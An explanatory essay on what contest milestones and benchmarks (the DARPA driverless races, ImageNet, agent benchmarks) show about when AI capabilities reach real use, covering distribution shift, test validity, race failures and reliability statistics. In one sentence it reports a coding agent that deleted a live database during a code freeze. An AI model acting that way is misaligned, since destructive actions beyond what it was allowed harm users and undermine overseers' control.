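# What competition milestones reveal and hide about when AI capabilities reach real use

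## How a contest result becomes a forecast of real-world use

AI and robotics researchers have long measured progress through public contests and benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A staged milestone is a result that a system achieves under conditions the organiser chose, such as a race finish, a tournament win or a test score. Many people read a milestone as a sign that machines will soon do the same thing in daily life. Sometimes they have been right, but in other cases everyday use took far longer than observers expected.

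Most of the evidence comes from four kinds of contest. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held races for driverless vehicles in the desert in 2004 and 2005 and in a mock city in 2007. According to DARPA's *Grand Challenge* page, the agency wanted technology for military use. RoboCup is a yearly robot football tournament whose founders hope robots will beat the human world champions by 2050. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and research teams competed to build software that could name the objects in them. Benchmarks for AI agents, such as SWE-bench and OSWorld, give an AI model tools like a code editor or a desktop computer and check whether it finishes a multi-step task.

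Deployment means use by people outside the team that built the system, for a real purpose and with real consequences. First service is the first time the public or paying customers could use the system with no human on the spot to take over. A driverless taxi with an employee behind the wheel does not meet this definition because it is still being tested. Wide use comes later, when the system does a large part of the work it is suited to. There is no agreed threshold for wide use, so any claim about it needs a stated measure. The delay is the time from a staged milestone to first service. The delay to wide use is a separate, longer figure.

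The choice of endpoint can greatly change the measured delay between a milestone and real use. GPS is an example, though it was not a contest entry. The US military began putting GPS satellites into orbit in 1978 to help it place bombs precisely. Rodney Brooks (2017), a roboticist who once headed MIT's main AI laboratory, recounts that the first operational use came in 1991, during Desert Storm, and that the military generally accepted the system only in the early 2000s. The delay was therefore 13 years to first use and more than 20 to general acceptance. The choice of starting point also affects the measured delay. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks remembers a 1987 talk that showed a self-driving car on a freeway outside Munich, twenty years before DARPA's race in the mock city.

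### From a score to a date

Using a contest result to forecast the year an AI capability will reach real-world use requires several inferences, each of which depends on its own assumption.

| Inference | What it assumes |
| --- | --- |
| From a score to ability under contest conditions | Luck, a quirk of the scoring or earlier sight of the answers does not explain the score |
| From ability under contest conditions to ability in the open | Real situations resemble the contest's, or the system copes just as well where they differ |
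| From ability in the open to reliability | A system that can do the task does it nearly every time |
| From reliability to an affordable product | Someone can build, sell and maintain the system for less than buyers will pay |
| From an affordable product to permission and adoption | Regulators allow it, and people change how they work in order to use it |
| From permission and adoption to a date | The forecaster knows roughly how long all of this takes |

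A headline often compresses the whole table into one sentence. Suppose a forecaster believes that, by a given year, each of the five inferences before the date has an 80% chance of holding, provided the ones above it hold. The chance that all five hold is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the conclusion is unlikely even though each step is likely.

Even the best current systems can answer a question correctly once and then fail on a repeat or a close variant. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, grouped in families of four closely related prompts. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When a model had to get a whole family right on four tries at each prompt, 16 answers in all, the average for the same five models fell to 85.8%. The single-try figure is enough for someone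 who wants help with one question, but the lower one is more useful to a firm that plans to run a process unattended.

A high price can delay a product after the engineering works. Long-range laser scanners gave the robots in DARPA's 2005 race their best view of the road. Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally* put the cost of each scanner at $25,000 to more than $100,000. DARPA's director, Tony Tether, told the magazine that the agency had not aimed to produce a robot the military could put directly into mass production.

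Permission and adoption depend on people who had no part in the contest. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate four stages: inventing AI methods, developing products, deciding to adopt them, and spreading them through the economy. They argue that each stage has its own speed limit. Factories are an extreme case, and a large manufacturer of factory control equipment told Brooks that it aims for three software upgrades every twenty years.

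Brooks maintains that even software typically takes 20 years or more to scale up, although another copy costs almost nothing when no new hardware is needed. His examples are Unix and its free descendant Linux. Chatbots fit this pattern when measured by share of work hours, but not by number of users. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan cites a figure of 40% of US adults using generative AI, reached within a few years of the first popular chatbots, and an estimate that this use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

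A contest result does not establish when a technology will reach real use. MIT Technology Review's *Champion Robot Car Declared* (2007) reported a consensus after DARPA's 2007 race that the technology would reach vehicles for farming, mining and space exploration within a few years, but that fully autonomous consumer cars were probably at least a decade away. Both forecasts followed the same race, so the gap between them came from beliefs about what had to happen afterward.

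### When the test and the world contain different situations

A model's score on a random sample of cases indicates how it will do on unseen cases from the same source. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), this well-established argument is arguably machine learning's standard form of inference. Forecasting real use requires more, because the cases a system meets in use seldom come from the source the organiser drew the test from. A difference between test cases and cases in use is called distribution shift.

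Write s for a situation, m(s) for the system's success rate in it, and p(s) for how often the situation comes up. Expected performance is then the average of m(s) over all situations, each counted in proportion to its frequency:

expected performance = Σ p(s) × m(s)

A contest estimates this sum using the contest's frequencies, but the sum that matters to users uses real-world frequencies. The two sums can differ even if the system, and so every value of m(s), stays the same.

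Take an invented delivery robot and two kinds of pavement.

| Pavement | Share of test deliveries | Share of city deliveries | Robot's success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | 95% | 60% | 99% |
| Crowded | 5% | 40% | 70% |

On the test course, the robot succeeds 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 97.6% of the time. In the city, it succeeds 0.60 × 0.99 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 87.4% of the time. Failures rise from about one delivery in 40 to one in eight. A rival robot that succeeds on 95% of deliveries on either kind of pavement would lose the contest but perform much better in the city.

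A buyer who knew both success rates could recalculate the overall rate using the city's frequencies. But a contest of 200 deliveries would include only ten on crowded pavements, too few to estimate the 70% reliably, and a course without crowds would provide no estimate. The frequencies can also change after deployment. Pedestrians who learn that the robot always gives way may step in front of it more often.

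Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Islands*, apply the same comparison to AI agents, but measure five properties, including reliability and safety, instead of a single success rate. They are mainly concerned with rare, damaging situations, and cite a coding agent that deleted a live database during a code freeze. A plain average would count that as one failure among many, so their method lets the evaluator give such situations extra weight.

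The mix of tasks in benchmarks can differ widely from the mix in real work. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) matched the tasks in 43 agent benchmarks to US occupations. The tasks cluster heavily in computer and mathematical work, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Management work, which they estimate is 88% digital, makes up only 1.4% of the benchmark examples, and legal work, at 70% digital, makes up 0.3%. They attribute the imbalance mostly to convenience, since programming tasks are easy to specify and check. The mismatch hardly matters for forecasting how programmers will use coding tools, but it matters a great deal when agent scores are used as a guide to office work in general.

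### What a test measures and what it predicts

Psychologists faced these problems earlier, when testing people. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) set out the vocabulary that AI researchers now borrow. Predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts a later result outside the test. To study it, an investigator gives the test, measures the outcome later and computes the correlation between them. In the paper's example, a worker's score on a block test may predict something an employer cares about, even though the employer does not care whether the worker can manipulate blocks.

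Construct validity is whether a test measures the attribute people say it measures, such as anxiety in a patient or reasoning in a language model. No single result can settle that, so researchers need several kinds of evidence. For example, two tests of the same attribute should agree, and groups expected to differ in it should get different scores.

Narayanan points out that AI can pass the bar exam, but a lawyer's job is not to answer bar exam questions all day. Exam scores might still help predict how well human candidates, who bring many other abilities to the job, will perform as lawyers. No one has measured that correlation for AI, and there is no reason to assume it carries over.

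Evidence on either kind of validity is thin for AI benchmarks. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed 445 articles introducing language-model benchmarks and found that 53.4% presented evidence of construct validity. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The review stops at 2024, so it misses most of the recent agent benchmarks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a later comparison of 56 benchmarks, suggests that the problem persists. In some cases, benchmarks with a similar format agreed with one another more closely than benchmarks meant to measure the same concept.

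Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested whether benchmark scores predict performance on other tasks. They ran 23 models on four well-known common-sense benchmarks and on eight other tasks that require common sense, such as working out what a speaker implies. The benchmark scores helped predict results on a few of the tasks, even after the researchers controlled for model size and general ability, but were poor predictors on others, including sarcasm. Versions of the benchmarks with faulty or ambiguous questions removed or reworded did no better. The eight tasks were also small tests, some with fewer than a hundred items, so even a good correlation would not have shown that the scores predict success in deployment.

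The two kinds of evidence can also conflict. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed twelve benchmarks, four of them about economically useful work. Those four did not form a distinct factor in the scores, which is evidence against their measuring a separate ability. Yet the full set of scores held predictive information that a single overall index missed.

Comparisons with real outcomes are rarer still. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 deployment cases in which good test results did not lead to real usefulness. One is a widely used hospital model for detecting sepsis that did well in internal validation and then missed 67% of sepsis cases. Because the cases were chosen to illustrate the gap between test results and usefulness, they cannot show how common it is. There is even less evidence for predicting when real use will arrive, because estimating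 a correlation requires many pairs of score and outcome, and a contest like DARPA's supplies only one.

### Performance and competence

Brooks's 2017 essay lists seven mistakes in predictions about AI, and one of them explains why people so readily make the leap from a contest to everyday use. People constantly estimate what others can do from a small sample of behaviour. If a stranger gives sensible street directions, we suppose he can also explain how to pay on the bus. The habit works with people because human abilities go together. But when people hear that a machine has performed some task, they credit it with the general competence of a person who could do the same.

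His example was software that could label a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park". A person who gave that label could also say roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether people can eat it, but the labelling systems of 2017 could not answer any questions.

The example has aged, since current models routinely answer questions about photographs, but machine abilities still come in different combinations from human ones. Models of the generation that produces new mathematics can miscount the coffee mugs without steam in a picture, and Kelly and colleagues traced 73% of the wrong answers in their test to visual perception. But they kept only questions that at least one model had already failed, and their human raters scored 90.8% on the original versions of the questions, below the best models' single-try results. They also didn't measure how consistent people would be over 16 answers.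 The study therefore supports Brooks's view that machine abilities don't combine as human ones do, but it doesn't show whether people are more dependable.

Tether instead argued for the DARPA races on the grounds that a win proves the task possible. He told Scientific American that he wanted to "take the technical excuse off the table", and after the 2007 race he said that once someone shows a thing can be done, others turn up who believe they can do it better. He is right that one success is enough to refute a claim of impossibility, at least for the task as the organiser set it. But a failed contest proves much less. No vehicle finished DARPA's desert course in March 2004, and about nineteen months later five finished its successor.

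A contest may speed up the real-world use it seems to predict. The leaders of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams both said investors had made them lucrative offers in the days before the 2005 race.

Brooks accepts that a demonstration can show something is possible, but he objects to the further claims people add. Tether made such a claim at the finish line in 2005. In remarks quoted in Fierce Sensors' *Aye, Robot*, he said that the Wright brothers' flight had "proved it could be done", and that robotics would now take off as aviation had. The race supported the comparison with the first flight. The prediction about robotics also depended on reliable machines, buyers and permission to operate, and Tether did not say when those would come.

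## Prepared courses and scripted traffic in the DARPA races

The DARPA races grew out of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2001, which called for a third of the military's ground vehicles to be unmanned by 2015. *Progress in Self-Driving Vehicles* (Urmson, 2015) recounts that the National Research Council, which advised the government on science, concluded in 2002 that the military could not reach this goal and should pursue other strategies. DARPA then tried offering prizes of $1 million for the 2004 race, $2 million for 2005 and $3.5 million shared among the top three in 2007.

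In 2015, the target year, driverless vehicles were still being tested. A survey of the field by Chris Urmson, who had directed technology for the team that won in 2007, describes Google's experimental cars and the driver-assistance features that carmakers were developing, but mentions no military fleet of the kind Congress had asked for. The council's judgement, made before the first race, was a better guide to the state of the technology in 2015 than the successful races that followed.

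| Race | Course | Starters | Finishers | Moving traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2004 | 142 miles of desert | 15 | None | None |
| October 2005 | 132 miles of desert | 23 | 5, one of them past the time limit | None |
| November 2007 | About 53 miles, mostly streets on a closed air base | 11 | 6, three of them without human intervention | Rival robots and human-driven cars |

### From 7 miles to 132

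In 2004 the best vehicle, Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm, covered 7.4 miles of the 142-mile course. Nineteen months later Stanford's Stanley won the second race in 6 hours 54 minutes, and two Carnegie Mellon vehicles finished within about 20 minutes of it. The fifth finisher, a 30,000-pound truck called TerraMax, took almost 13 hours, over the ten-hour limit. All but one of the 23 starters went farther than Sandstorm had in 2004.

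The distances travelled exaggerate the improvement from 2004 to 2005. A vehicle on a fixed route gets only as far as the first thing it cannot handle, and the 2004 route had very sharp switchbacks near the beginning. Sandstorm went off the road in a hairpin and got stuck on an embankment. It might have managed many of the 135 miles it never reached. In 2005 the hardest stretch, a winding mountain road called Beer Bottle Pass, came near the end, so a vehicle with the same weakness could have travelled much farther before it failed. The 2005 course was still difficult, with less climbing than the first but more curves and generally narrower roads.

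The nearest thing to a controlled comparison took place in July 2005, when the Stanford team ran Stanley over the 2004 course. According to Stanford Magazine's *drivers not wanted*, the vehicle covered the whole route but had several incidents, any one of which would have ruined its chances in a race. This is strong evidence that the vehicles had improved, because no 2004 entrant had got past 5% of the same course. The result may slightly overstate Stanley's ability, since the team also used the old course to gather test data and to record how a human driver slowed down on its rough sections.

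DARPA also had a stronger field to choose from in 2005. It had admitted 15 vehicles to the 2004 race, although only seven had completed the qualifying course. In 2005 it cut 43 semifinalists to 23, all of which had completed that year's qualifying course at least once. This stricter selection helps explain why so few broke down in the opening miles, but most of the change from no finishers to five came from better vehicles.

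### A route in a file

Neither desert race required a vehicle to plan its own overall route. Two hours before the 2005 start, DARPA gave each team a file with the route. *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006) reports that the file listed 2,935 waypoints, on average 72 metres apart and closer together in turns. For each stretch it also gave a speed limit between 5 and 50 mph and the width of the permitted corridor, which ranged from 3 to 30 metres and generally followed the width of the road. The race was therefore mainly a test of finding the road surface and avoiding obstacles at speed.

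Urmson recalls that several of the successful teams combined the supplied route with public data, including high-resolution aerial photographs, which had recently become available. This gave their vehicles some information about the terrain before they reached it. Some teams used the two hours to set a path and speed by hand.

Stanley's team relied on on-board learning instead. Its software smoothed the supplied route in about 20 seconds on a laptop, and the vehicle received no other information about the course. Urmson cites his own Carnegie Mellon team's work for the use of outside map data, and that team's two vehicles finished 11 and 20 minutes behind Stanley. Human preparation and on-board learning therefore produced nearly the same times on this course. The finishing order did not show how either approach would perform on a road that nobody had photographed or described in a file.

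DARPA also removed the problem of other traffic. The robots started at five-minute intervals, and when a faster one caught a slower one, officials paused the slower one so the faster one could drive around it. Even in the decisive pass of 2005, Stanley took the lead by driving around H1ghlander, one of the Carnegie Mellon vehicles, which DARPA had paused.

### How Stanley learned to judge the ground

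Before both desert races, DARPA told the teams that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could physically cover the whole course. The Stanford team concluded that software would decide the result. The software mainly had to handle static difficulties, such as rocks, ruts, fence posts and drops, which do not react to the vehicle.

Stanley carried five laser scanners on its roof, each tilted to sweep a line across the ground ahead. The software divided the ground into a grid, compared the heights of nearby laser points, and marked an obstacle wherever two points differed by more than a set height, such as 15 centimetres. But an error of less than half a degree in the vehicle's estimate of its own tilt could make flat road look like an obstacle, and in a test set the rule marked 12.6% of drivable ground as blocked.

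Thrun and colleagues found that the false height differences grew with the time between the two laser readings, because the tilt estimate drifted. They therefore gave the software a statistical model in which the expected error grows with elapsed time. The software then treated a large height difference as good evidence of a rock if the readings were nearly simultaneous, and as weaker evidence if they were further apart.

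Labelling terrain by hand to tune the model's several settings would have been tedious, so a person drove the vehicle over clear ground instead. The software labelled everything under the wheels as drivable and strips to either side as obstacles, then adjusted the settings to fit these labels. On separate test data, the share of drivable ground wrongly marked as blocked fell from 12.6% to 0.002%. The share of the side strips marked as obstacles hardly changed, from 22.6% to 22.0%, and was low both times because much of the ground beside a desert road is also flat.

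The lasers could detect obstacles only about 22 metres ahead, far enough for Stanley to drive at 25 mph. The team had estimated from the 2004 course that it would need to reach 35 mph. A colour camera could cover 70 metres, but a road's appearance changes with light, dust and surface. So the software learned the colours of the patch of road that the lasers had just found clear, and searched for the same colours farther ahead. In a qualifying run it adjusted from pavement to grass in less than a second. Colour alone was too unreliable for steering, so the camera controlled only speed. If it did not find a clear corridor extending 40 metres ahead, Stanley slowed to the 25 mph that the lasers alone allowed.

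Stanley also had fewer obstacles to swerve around because it stayed near the middle of the road. Its software used the laser map to estimate where both edges of the road were. Rocks and posts on desert roads are mostly at the edges, so staying near the middle kept the vehicle clear of most obstacles, whether or not it had detected them. The team found this technique highly effective.

All of these methods depend on the surroundings staying still. Two laser readings of a rock are comparable because the rock has not moved between them, and the middle of the road is safe because no fence post will move into it. Montemerlo (2008), of the Stanford team, modestly described the result of the desert races as vehicles that could follow a desert trail at average speeds of nearly 20 mph.

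### The mock city

DARPA held the third race, the Urban Challenge, at the former George Air Force Base in Victorville, California, mainly on the streets of its old housing area. Vehicles had to obey California's traffic rules while merging, parking, overtaking and waiting their turn at intersections. Of the 89 teams that applied, 35 reached the eight-day qualifying event. DARPA had planned to admit 20 of them to the final but admitted only 11, mainly because people would be driving among the robots.

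Teams again received a map in advance. DARPA's account of the event says they got it on 1 November, two days before the final, while *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008), a joint study by two of the teams, says 24 hours before. The file gave the positions of roads, lanes, junctions and individual parking spaces. Five minutes before launch, teams received a second file listing the checkpoints to visit and their order. DARPA maintained that this made the race "a truly autonomous driving test", though the teams already had a detailed map of the town.

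DARPA limited the driving in other ways. The event called for speeds of up to 30 mph, and the winner averaged about 14 mph. DARPA guaranteed that the assigned parking spaces would be empty. These limits left plenty for the software to do, but they eliminated high-speed crashes and long searches for parking.

Accounts of the amount of traffic differ. The winning team, from Carnegie Mellon and its industrial partners, reported 50 human-driven cars. DARPA, which supplied the traffic cars, counted 30 of them, with professional drivers, safety cages and radios. It counted more than 50 vehicles in total, which is consistent with 30 traffic cars, 11 robots and a chase car behind each robot, or 52 vehicles. About 40 of these had human drivers, but only 30 were there to create traffic.

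The driver of each chase car could pause or disable the robot in front by radio, and a control centre could stop every robot on the course at once. DARPA also laid more than four miles of concrete barriers to create its test courses. Both measures protected people, but they altered the driving. In one qualifying area the barriers stood at the lane edges, which left little room for error, while a car that drifts slightly wide on an ordinary street usually has more space.

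Officials also fixed problems that no city would have fixed for a driver. Just before the start, Boss, the modified Chevrolet Tahoe that went on to win, lost its GPS signal. Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues (2008) attributed the loss in *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* to interference from a giant television screen newly placed near the start, which DARPA then switched off.

Almost half the field was out by mid-morning. An official stopped TerraMax moments before it would have driven into a building, and another robot left the road and entered a carport. Six vehicles finished. Boss placed first, with the Stanford and Virginia Tech vehicles 19 and 26 minutes behind it. The other three, from Cornell, MIT and the University of Pennsylvania, needed some human intervention.

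### Why traffic is harder than terrain

Software has to detect a rock to get past it, but to get past a car it also has to establish that the car is moving and estimate where it will be in a few seconds. An error at any stage carries over into the next. The other driver may also respond to what the robot does, and the desert races did not have this interactive difficulty.

Even recognising motion is hard from a moving vehicle. As a robot approaches a wall, its sensors pick up more of it, which can make the wall seem to move. MIT's robot, Talos, therefore treated an object as moving only if its laser system measured a speed of at least 3 metres per second, about 7 mph. Talos then mistook fewer walls for moving objects, but it also treated slow cars as stationary.

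Boss instead classified an object as a vehicle only if it had recently moved and was in a lane or parking lot. As a result, Boss would wait as long behind a barrel as behind a stopped car while its software tried to classify the object.

To predict where other cars would go, Boss's software extended their current motion over short intervals and, over longer ones, assumed they would follow the lanes on its map. During a qualifying run, Boss stopped for about 20 seconds at a corner, then drove for a while across the centre line. Its team had redrawn the supplied lanes from aerial photographs and had got the inner ones wrong. Boss didn't use those lane shapes for its own steering, but it did use them to predict the paths of other cars, so it predicted that those cars would enter its lane. The mistake would have had no effect on an empty road.

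A similar false prediction nearly ended Boss's race in the final. An oncoming robot partly hid the chase car behind it, and Boss's software misjudged which way the chase car was pointing and calculated that it was entering Boss's lane. Boss braked and swerved towards a concrete wall, just as DARPA paused the whole course because of something elsewhere. When the race resumed, Boss was too close to the wall for its software to find a safe path. Boss turned its wheels on the spot for about a minute, until its position estimate shifted by 2 centimetres and the software found a path.

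Some of Boss's trouble came from detecting obstacles that did not exist. In qualifying, it rolled off a kerb and raised a cloud of dust, which its software recorded as a solid obstacle. The dust was at the edge of a blind spot, where the software did not erase obstacles, so the record remained after the air cleared. In the final, Boss also hesitated where a dirt road met pavement, because a badly calibrated laser briefly registered the sloping ground as an obstacle.

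In the desert, dust and slopes can also make a robot detect obstacles that aren't there, a problem Stanley's designers had dealt with. Traffic caused the same kind of error in a different way. Boss was waiting behind a car at a stop line, and when the car pulled away, a bug kept it in the list of obstacles. Every new attempt to plan a path forward failed, and Boss eventually made a U-turn and drove an extra 2.7 kilometres.

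Boss got out of these situations with an elaborate recovery system that tried progressively riskier manoeuvres until one worked. Urmson, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Autonomous Driving in Traffic*, count 17 uses of it in the final. The mildest response was enough in 14 of them, usually with no sign that a spectator would notice. The other three took up more than half of the 11 minutes Boss spent in recovery. The system was an achievement, but it also meant that a run that looked clean could contain many internal failures.

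Other drivers' responses create a problem that better sensors alone will not solve. Talos decided when to cross a junction partly by estimating how soon an approaching vehicle would arrive. When that vehicle stopped, the estimated time became infinite, and Talos set off. Twice during the final, the other vehicle was a robot that had also stopped at the junction, and both then moved at once. In one case, Talos swerved to avoid Virginia Tech's Odin. In the other, it crossed in front of Ben, the University of Pennsylvania's car, and Ben stopped.

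A longer muddle developed when Knight Rider, from the University of Central Florida, stalled at a junction. Cornell's Skynet waited behind the queue, then pulled out to pass, as the rules allowed. This was a reasonable response, but it created a problem for two more robots that turned into the road and came towards it. Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA Urban Challenge 2007*, apparently giving a spectator's view of the scene, reports that Skynet "froze as well". Fletcher and colleagues, who had the logs, explain that DARPA paused Skynet twice and that between the pauses it pulled over because it could not get back into its lane.

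In Washington Technology's 2008 article *Pedal to the metal*, Urmson said that drivers in dense traffic make eye contact and gesture to settle who goes first, and that this is hard for a machine. He added that pedestrians are even harder to predict than cars, because a car can go only where its wheels point.

Urmson and colleagues noticed that human drivers near Boss adapted quickly and formed their own ideas of how it worked. This suggests that people may help by learning robots' habits, instead of robots having to learn theirs. But the drivers in the final were professionals who knew they were in a robot race, and people on public streets might adapt more slowly or take advantage of the robots.

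### The collision between MIT and Cornell

In the day's best-documented failure, Skynet and Talos caused a crash that neither robot would have had alone. They met at a junction leading onto the main circuit about four and a half hours into the race. Fletcher and colleagues reconstructed the crash from both vehicles' logs.

1. Skynet reached a sharp turn beside concrete barriers. Its software had drawn the lane by joining DARPA's waypoints with straight lines, which cut off part of the bend, and the barriers filled much of what was left. Small variations in the laser readings kept making the path look blocked, so Skynet braked repeatedly.
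2. A phantom obstacle appeared in the lane for about two seconds. Skynet stopped hard and switched to its routine for blocked roads, which reversed it by one car length.
3. Talos came up behind Skynet's chase car. Because of a bug, the lane in Talos's internal map was 3 metres too wide on the left. Talos drove past the chase car instead of queuing behind it.
4. At the stop line, Talos checked for traffic from the left, found none and started around Skynet. Its software had classed Skynet as a cluster of fixed objects and made no prediction of where it would go.
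5. Skynet's readings shifted again, its path now registered as clear, and it moved forward at about 1.5 metres per second, half the speed at which Talos's laser system would have treated it as moving. Skynet's planner ignored Talos, which was outside the lane it had drawn. Its side-facing lasers could not measure speed, and it began to track Talos as a moving vehicle only a second before impact.
6. Talos turned right to line up with its lane and cut across Skynet's front. Its software found the planned path blocked about half a second before contact, too late to stop.

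Both robots finished the race with only scrapes. Several of these faults would have been harmless alone. Skynet's phantom obstacle would have delayed it by a few seconds on an empty road. Talos would have passed Skynet safely if Skynet had stayed still, and would have given way if Skynet had been going faster than 3 metres per second.

A human driver would probably have kept well back from a car that lurched, reversed and lurched again. Fletcher and colleagues report similar caution earlier in the race, when Skynet was stuck in the wrong lane. Ben's chase driver allowed for what Skynet might do next and mounted the kerb to get around it, although Ben had shown there was enough room to pass without mounting the kerb.

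Accounts differ on how many such collisions there were. Urmson and colleagues report one collision between vehicles, and DARPA calls the Cornell–MIT contact the first true accident of the day, but Fletcher and colleagues list two collisions between robots and five close calls. In the earlier collision, about three hours into the race, Talos ran into Caroline, a German entry, in an open area off the road. Caroline was creeping forward, but Talos's software had classed it as a fixed object, as it later did with Skynet.

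Two collisions is the better count. The MIT team had Talos's logs for both, checked them against the race webcast and invited the other teams to comment. The Boss team was in neither collision and gave its number in passing. In a separate incident at the qualifying event, according to DARPA, a robot struck one of the human-driven cars.

The close calls also show how much the event's safety depended on its staff. DARPA paused at least one robot in three of the five, though one of those pauses helped create the danger. Officials had stopped Knight Rider so that its chase car could catch up, and they expected Ben to continue in the next lane. But Ben was already moving into Knight Rider's lane, so officials had to pause Ben too. The robots might have resolved some of these encounters on their own, but a race with this much supervision cannot show how many.

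### What the winners warned about

In their 2008 paper, Boss's designers acknowledged that the race had left out pedestrians, traffic lights, varied weather and dense traffic, all of which are part of city driving. In a 2009 article, they added hostile drivers to the list and noted that because nobody sat in the robots, the contest avoided the question of how a person and a car should share control. The race therefore did not measure how well any vehicle would cope with these situations.

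Some gaps would have been easier to close than others. Traffic lights do not react to a robot, although Urmson noted in 2008 that they were difficult to read because their arrangement usually differs between junctions. Among pedestrians or in dense traffic, a vehicle has to deal with many people reacting to it at close range, which had proved difficult even with the small amount of traffic in Victorville.

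Boss drove more than 3,000 kilometres autonomously in 16 months of testing. The engineers kept a playbook of over 250 driving events, from stopping at a stop sign to getting through a jammed junction, and repeated these tests to check that new software had not broken anything that used to work. Endurance runs of at least six hours or 60 miles revealed a 2-millimetre gash in a wire that could cut the car's electrical power, a fault that no software test would have found.

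Urmson and colleagues still warned that testing against a fixed list of scenarios would probably not be good enough for a commercial vehicle, because it is too easy to "teach to the test" and build a system that passes reliably but cannot cope with a varied world. They had tried to reduce this risk by letting human drivers interact with Boss in ordinary but unscripted ways. They thought this could make the vehicle more robust but could not guarantee that it was correct.

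The warning applies to the race as well as the playbook. The team worked out what Boss would need to complete the challenge, then designed and tested it against those requirements. That was a sensible way to win, but it makes the winning vehicle a poor guide to how the same technology would perform on roads that weren't used to set the requirements.

They also wrote that no sensor on the market had enough range and coverage for city driving, and that the best one, a spinning laser unit on the roof, was unwieldy for a commercial car. They suggested letting a stuck vehicle ask a person for help instead of trying to recover by itself. Boss might have asked three times in its four-hour run, which they estimated would have saved about 15 minutes. This would be worthwhile only if such requests were rare.

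Urmson and colleagues' most serious warning was about verification, which means establishing that a driving system will behave correctly. Engineers could prove properties of an isolated part, such as a route-planning algorithm. But a whole vehicle depends on its sensors and on a model of its surroundings, and they knew of no formal method for proving properties of such a system, even where nothing else was moving.

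## What one successful run shows about reliability

If nobody can prove that a vehicle will drive correctly, the alternative is to run it and count its failures. A race produces only a few counts, but a simple model can turn them into a failure rate.

Suppose a vehicle is equally likely to break down in every mile, whatever happened in the miles before. Let λ be the expected number of race-ending failures per mile, and divide each mile into m short pieces. The vehicle gets through one piece with a probability of about 1 − λ/m, and through all the pieces of a d-mile course with a probability of about (1 − λ/m)^(md). As the pieces get shorter, this approaches an exponential:

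P(finish) = exp(−λ × d)

The average distance between failures is 1/λ miles. On a course exactly that long, the vehicle finishes only 37% of the time.

In DARPA's 2005 desert race, 5 of 23 vehicles finished a 132-mile course. If we assume a constant failure rate of λ per mile, setting exp(−132λ) equal to 5/23 gives a λ of about 0.0116, or an average of one race-ending failure every 86 miles. With so few vehicles, this estimate is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 50 to 160 miles.

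### Why the average vehicle misleads

The calculation treats the 23 vehicles as identical, but the distances at which they dropped out show that some were much more reliable than others. Fourteen failed in the first 30 miles, and only four of the other nine failed in the remaining 102. The field averaged one failure per 35 miles driven in the first stretch and one per 155 miles driven after it. Failures became rarer even though the hardest road came near the end, because most of the weak vehicles had already dropped out.

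Pooling therefore understates the reliability of the best vehicles and overstates that of the worst. It also distorts forecasts for longer trips. If the five finishers had gone straight on to a second course of the same length, the pooled rate implies that one of them would have completed it, while the later rate of one failure per 155 miles implies two.

Miles are also an imperfect measure of exposure. CajunBot, from the University of Louisiana, dropped out at mile 17 because its brake motor burned out during a pause of about fifty minutes. The motor would have burned out during a pause that long at the start line too.

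For the 2007 race, we have an estimate for one vehicle, Boss, which Urmson and colleagues thought might have requested help three times, or about once every 18 miles. At that rate, one in four five-mile taxi rides would need help. With only three events, the estimate is very rough, and the true average could plausibly be anywhere from one request every 6 miles to one every 85 miles. The figure doesn't mean Boss was less reliable than the desert vehicles, since it was driving in traffic and got out of all three situations by itself.

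### What a clean record rules out

Nobody died in the 2007 race. To see how much that says about safety, let p be the chance of a fatal accident in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)^n. By the usual 95% standard, a clean record excludes any p that would have made that record less than 5% likely. The highest value it leaves open is the solution of (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So:

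highest failure rate not excluded ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, Stanley's 132 miles without a race-ending failure show only, with 95% confidence, that it would average at least 44 miles between such failures. Even that estimate is generous, because people single out Stanley because it won, and the winner in a field of 23 has probably had some luck.

The six finishers of 2007 drove a total of about 317 miles, which rules out only fatal-accident rates above one per 106 miles. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, puts the US rate at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or one per 92 million. The race could have looked the same if the robots had been several hundred thousand times as deadly as human drivers. They also carried no one and drove slowly, which made deaths unlikely however badly the software drove.

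The race was far too short to show that robots crash as rarely as people, but it was long enough to show that these robots crashed far more often. The 11 robots drove at most about 580 miles in total and had two collisions with each other, or at best one every 290 miles. Kalra and Paddock's highest estimate for human drivers, which includes unreported crashes, is 382 per 100 million miles, or one every 262,000 miles. The comparison is a little unfair to the robots because many drivers would ignore scrapes as light as those in the race, but that doesn't account for a 900-fold difference.

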